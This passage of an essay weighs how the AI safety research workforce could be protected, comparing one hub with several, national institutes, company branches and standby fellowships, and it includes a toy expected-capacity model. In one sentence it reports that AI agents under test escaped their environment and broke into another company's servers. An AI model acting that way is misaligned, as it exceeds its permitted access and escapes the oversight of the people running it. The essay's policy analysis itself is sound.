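Safety researchers who work for a company lose their access when they lose their job. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' conflicting accounts of the reason.

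OpenAI said that the three had committed a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.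 The researchers also warned in the letter that the dismissals might discourage other employees from disagreeing openly.

The public record doesn't show which account is right. Either way, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to finding three such people new work, since METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It would be much harder to restore the access they had at OpenAI. Moving to another country wouldn't help unless an employer there had an agreement with one of the leading companies.

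### One hub or several

The evidence is mixed on whether established scientists work better when they are close together, which is the usual argument for a single hub. In Waldinger's data, losing co-authors hurt German professors' work but losing departmental colleagues did not. Keeping collaborators together may therefore be enough, and that doesn't require the whole field to live in one place. Students and future appointments suffered much more, so a second hub would have to be good enough to train people well.

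The San Francisco Bay Area also has most of the leading companies. Someone who meets their engineers every week hears about problems before anyone writes them up. That advantage is shrinking as the companies open large offices elsewhere, and informal contact doesn't give an outsider the right to study an unreleased model.

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* supports expansion but says hubs are difficult to start. The few people who could set one up well have other valuable work to do. Researchers also hesitate to move to a city without a hub, and funders hesitate to open an office where there are no researchers. A hub can avoid some of these problems by growing out of an existing institution, as Hirzebruch's group did in Bonn.

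However, having several hubs would let people who can't uproot their families enter the field. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as cities with many technology workers and no safety hub. A shared office in each city could house new organisations, remote workers and students. These offices would probably help with recruitment if somebody also pays for jobs. They would do little to protect researchers from a change in American visa rules, because six of the seven cities are in the United States.

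Researchers in separate hubs may also think more independently. The same essay says the British and Bay Area communities differ in identity and priorities, and argues that the resulting debate improves the work on both sides. French mathematics shows the danger of concentration, since subjects that Bourbaki neglected fared badly in Paris. But distance doesn't guarantee independence if everyone applies to the same funder. Of the conference papers counted above, 120 credited Open Philanthropy, while ten credited the next philanthropic funder.

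That dependence also weakens the argument that several hubs protect the field. A new visa rule affects one country, but if a large funder changed its priorities or a company stopped giving outsiders access, researchers in Berkeley and London could lose their work in the same month.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model can show when the protection gained by spreading researchers across countries is worth losing the benefits of working in one place. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

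Suppose a planner is thinking about the next ten years. Let p be the chance that a given hub is lost in that time, through a visa ban, say, or the closure of its main employers. Let r1 be the share of the lost research capacity that the field recovers if there was only one hub, and r2 the share it recovers if there was a second. Finally, let b be the extra output per researcher from having everybody in one place instead of two. The expected capacity per researcher is then:

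One hub: (1 + b) × (1 − p × (1 − r1))

Two hubs: 1 − p × (1 − r2)

If p = 0.2, r1 = 0.3 and r2 = 0.8, then before counting the gain from working in one place, one hub yields 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86 and two hubs yield 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. One hub matches two when (1 + b) × 0.86 = 0.96, or b ≈ 0.12. Two hubs therefore do better only if working in one place raises productivity by less than about 12 percent.

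Splitting researchers between two hubs lowers the expected loss only because, if disaster strikes one, the other can take in its researchers, so that more of the lost capacity comes back. The split doesn't change the expected share of researchers who lose their place. Two hubs mean two chances of a disaster, and if each has half the researchers, the expected share is ½p + ½p = p, the same as with one hub. If r2 equals r1, two hubs yield 0.86, and one hub is better for any positive b.

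Splitting does change the range of outcomes. If a single hub has a 20 percent chance of being lost, two hubs with the same but independent risks have a 4 percent chance of both being lost and a 36 percent chance of at least one being lost. Someone who thinks the last few hundred safety researchers matter far more than the rest might accept a lower average to reduce the chance of losing everyone. The formulas leave this out because they treat every researcher as equally valuable.

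The answer also depends heavily on p and r2. This table keeps r1 at 0.3 and gives the value of b below which two hubs do better:

| Chance of losing a hub | Second hub recovers half (r2 = 0.5) | Second hub recovers most (r2 = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 12% |
| 40% | 11% | 28% |

Shared risks lower these limits. Suppose the field recovers 80 percent of the capacity if the second hub survives and 30 percent if it doesn't. If each hub has an independent 20 percent risk of being destroyed, the average recovery is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7, and the limit on b falls from 12 to 9 percent. If one cause always destroyed both hubs, the second would offer no protection.

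The value of b is unknown. American professors who changed universities published about as much as before, which suggests that b is low for established people. Gross and Sampat's work on wartime research suggests that concentration can bring large gains over decades, as firms and skilled workers gather. Values of 5 percent and 25 percent are both reasonable estimates of b, and at p = 0.2 they lead to opposite decisions.

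An r2 of 0.8 is also a demanding assumption. If 1,100 people worked in two equal hubs and one closed, the other would have to find places for about 440 newcomers, roughly four times the technical staff that the British institute built up in three years. If the remaining hub had no extra posts, the newcomers would compete with the people already there, as Soviet mathematicians did with young Americans in the 1990s.

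### National institutes, branches and a joint laboratory

A government institute can start quickly and has more influence over companies than a university does. Besides the British institute, the FTE count includes about 50 people at the European Union's AI Office and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But as in Istanbul, ministers who hire people quickly can also refuse to renew their contracts. A national institute would be a safer refuge if foreign staff had a route to permanent posts and residence from the start. It is less useful if it has to reserve sensitive work for the country's citizens.

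Company branches solve the problem of access because their staff keep the same models, computers and colleagues. Constantin (2026) reports in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that Anthropic has taken space in London for 800 people, about four times its London staff at the time, and that OpenAI has opened its first permanent British office. AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of office space in the city in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025.

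If American visa rules tightened, a company could move a whole team to such an office, much as Oppenheimer moved university groups to Los Alamos. That would preserve more capacity than hiring the same people one at a time. But a branch would not protect researchers from the company's own decisions. Someone OpenAI dismissed in San Francisco could hardly expect to continue at its London office. The branches also make hiring harder for others. Constantin describes them bidding up salaries for people British startups want to hire, and safety nonprofits probably face the same pressure. It is unclear how many of the 800 places are for safety work.

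A joint international laboratory would depend less on any single company or government. Its supporters often call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory. CERN's history partly supports the idea, because its shared experiments connected Soviet and Western physicists before 1991.

Such a laboratory would take years to negotiate, though, and a smaller project may be set up first, as the IHES was when Hirzebruch was hoping for a European institute. Particle physicists also had a machine that the member states owned together. A safety laboratory would have to persuade companies to share their models or spend enormous sums building its own. If all its staff worked on one site, it would be another single hub, though a politically safer one.

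### Visits, remote grants and standby fellowships

Smaller schemes could begin much sooner. Shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London already house independent researchers and young organisations, and could host more foreign guests. As in Bonn, such visits can't replace lost jobs, but guests meet people who can help them in an emergency. Early emigrants helped former colleagues get out of Germany, and somebody who has spent three months in London will know several people there who can vouch for them.

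There are many AI safety fellowships, but most serve newcomers. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) covers programmes for people outside the usual routes into the field, and lists the Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. Programmes typically accept applications for a short period once or twice a year. A researcher who loses a job just after a deadline may wait many months for the next one, so an emergency programme would need to accept applications at any time.

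Remote grants would suit people who have lost an American visa and gone home, or who never got one. The grants would have to be far larger than the $500 that Soros paid each Soviet scientist, but salaries in Warsaw or Bangalore are much lower than in San Francisco. A remote researcher can work well on theory, governance or models with freely downloadable weights. Researchers would still need a company's permission to work on unreleased models, and many experiments would need a computing budget as large as the salary.

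Under a standby fellowship, a host institution would agree in advance to give a named researcher a two-year post, an account on its computers and help with a visa, and a funder would promise the salary. The researcher would take up the post only after losing a job or the right to stay in their current country. The timing matters because help can arrive too late, as some of the Rockefeller Foundation's grants did under its 1940 programme, when the scholars could no longer leave Europe.

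Standby places also let researchers keep the present hub. In the example above, suppose they raised the recovery after losing the only hub from 30 to 60 percent. Ignoring b, expected capacity would rise by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, the equivalent of 66 researchers in a field of 1,100, and the largest bills would come only if the hub were lost. The weak point is that hosts might not keep their promises if several hundred people needed places at once. A funder could test this cheaply by asking each host to take two or three of its named researchers for a month every year, which would also show whether the visas, computer accounts and access agreements work.
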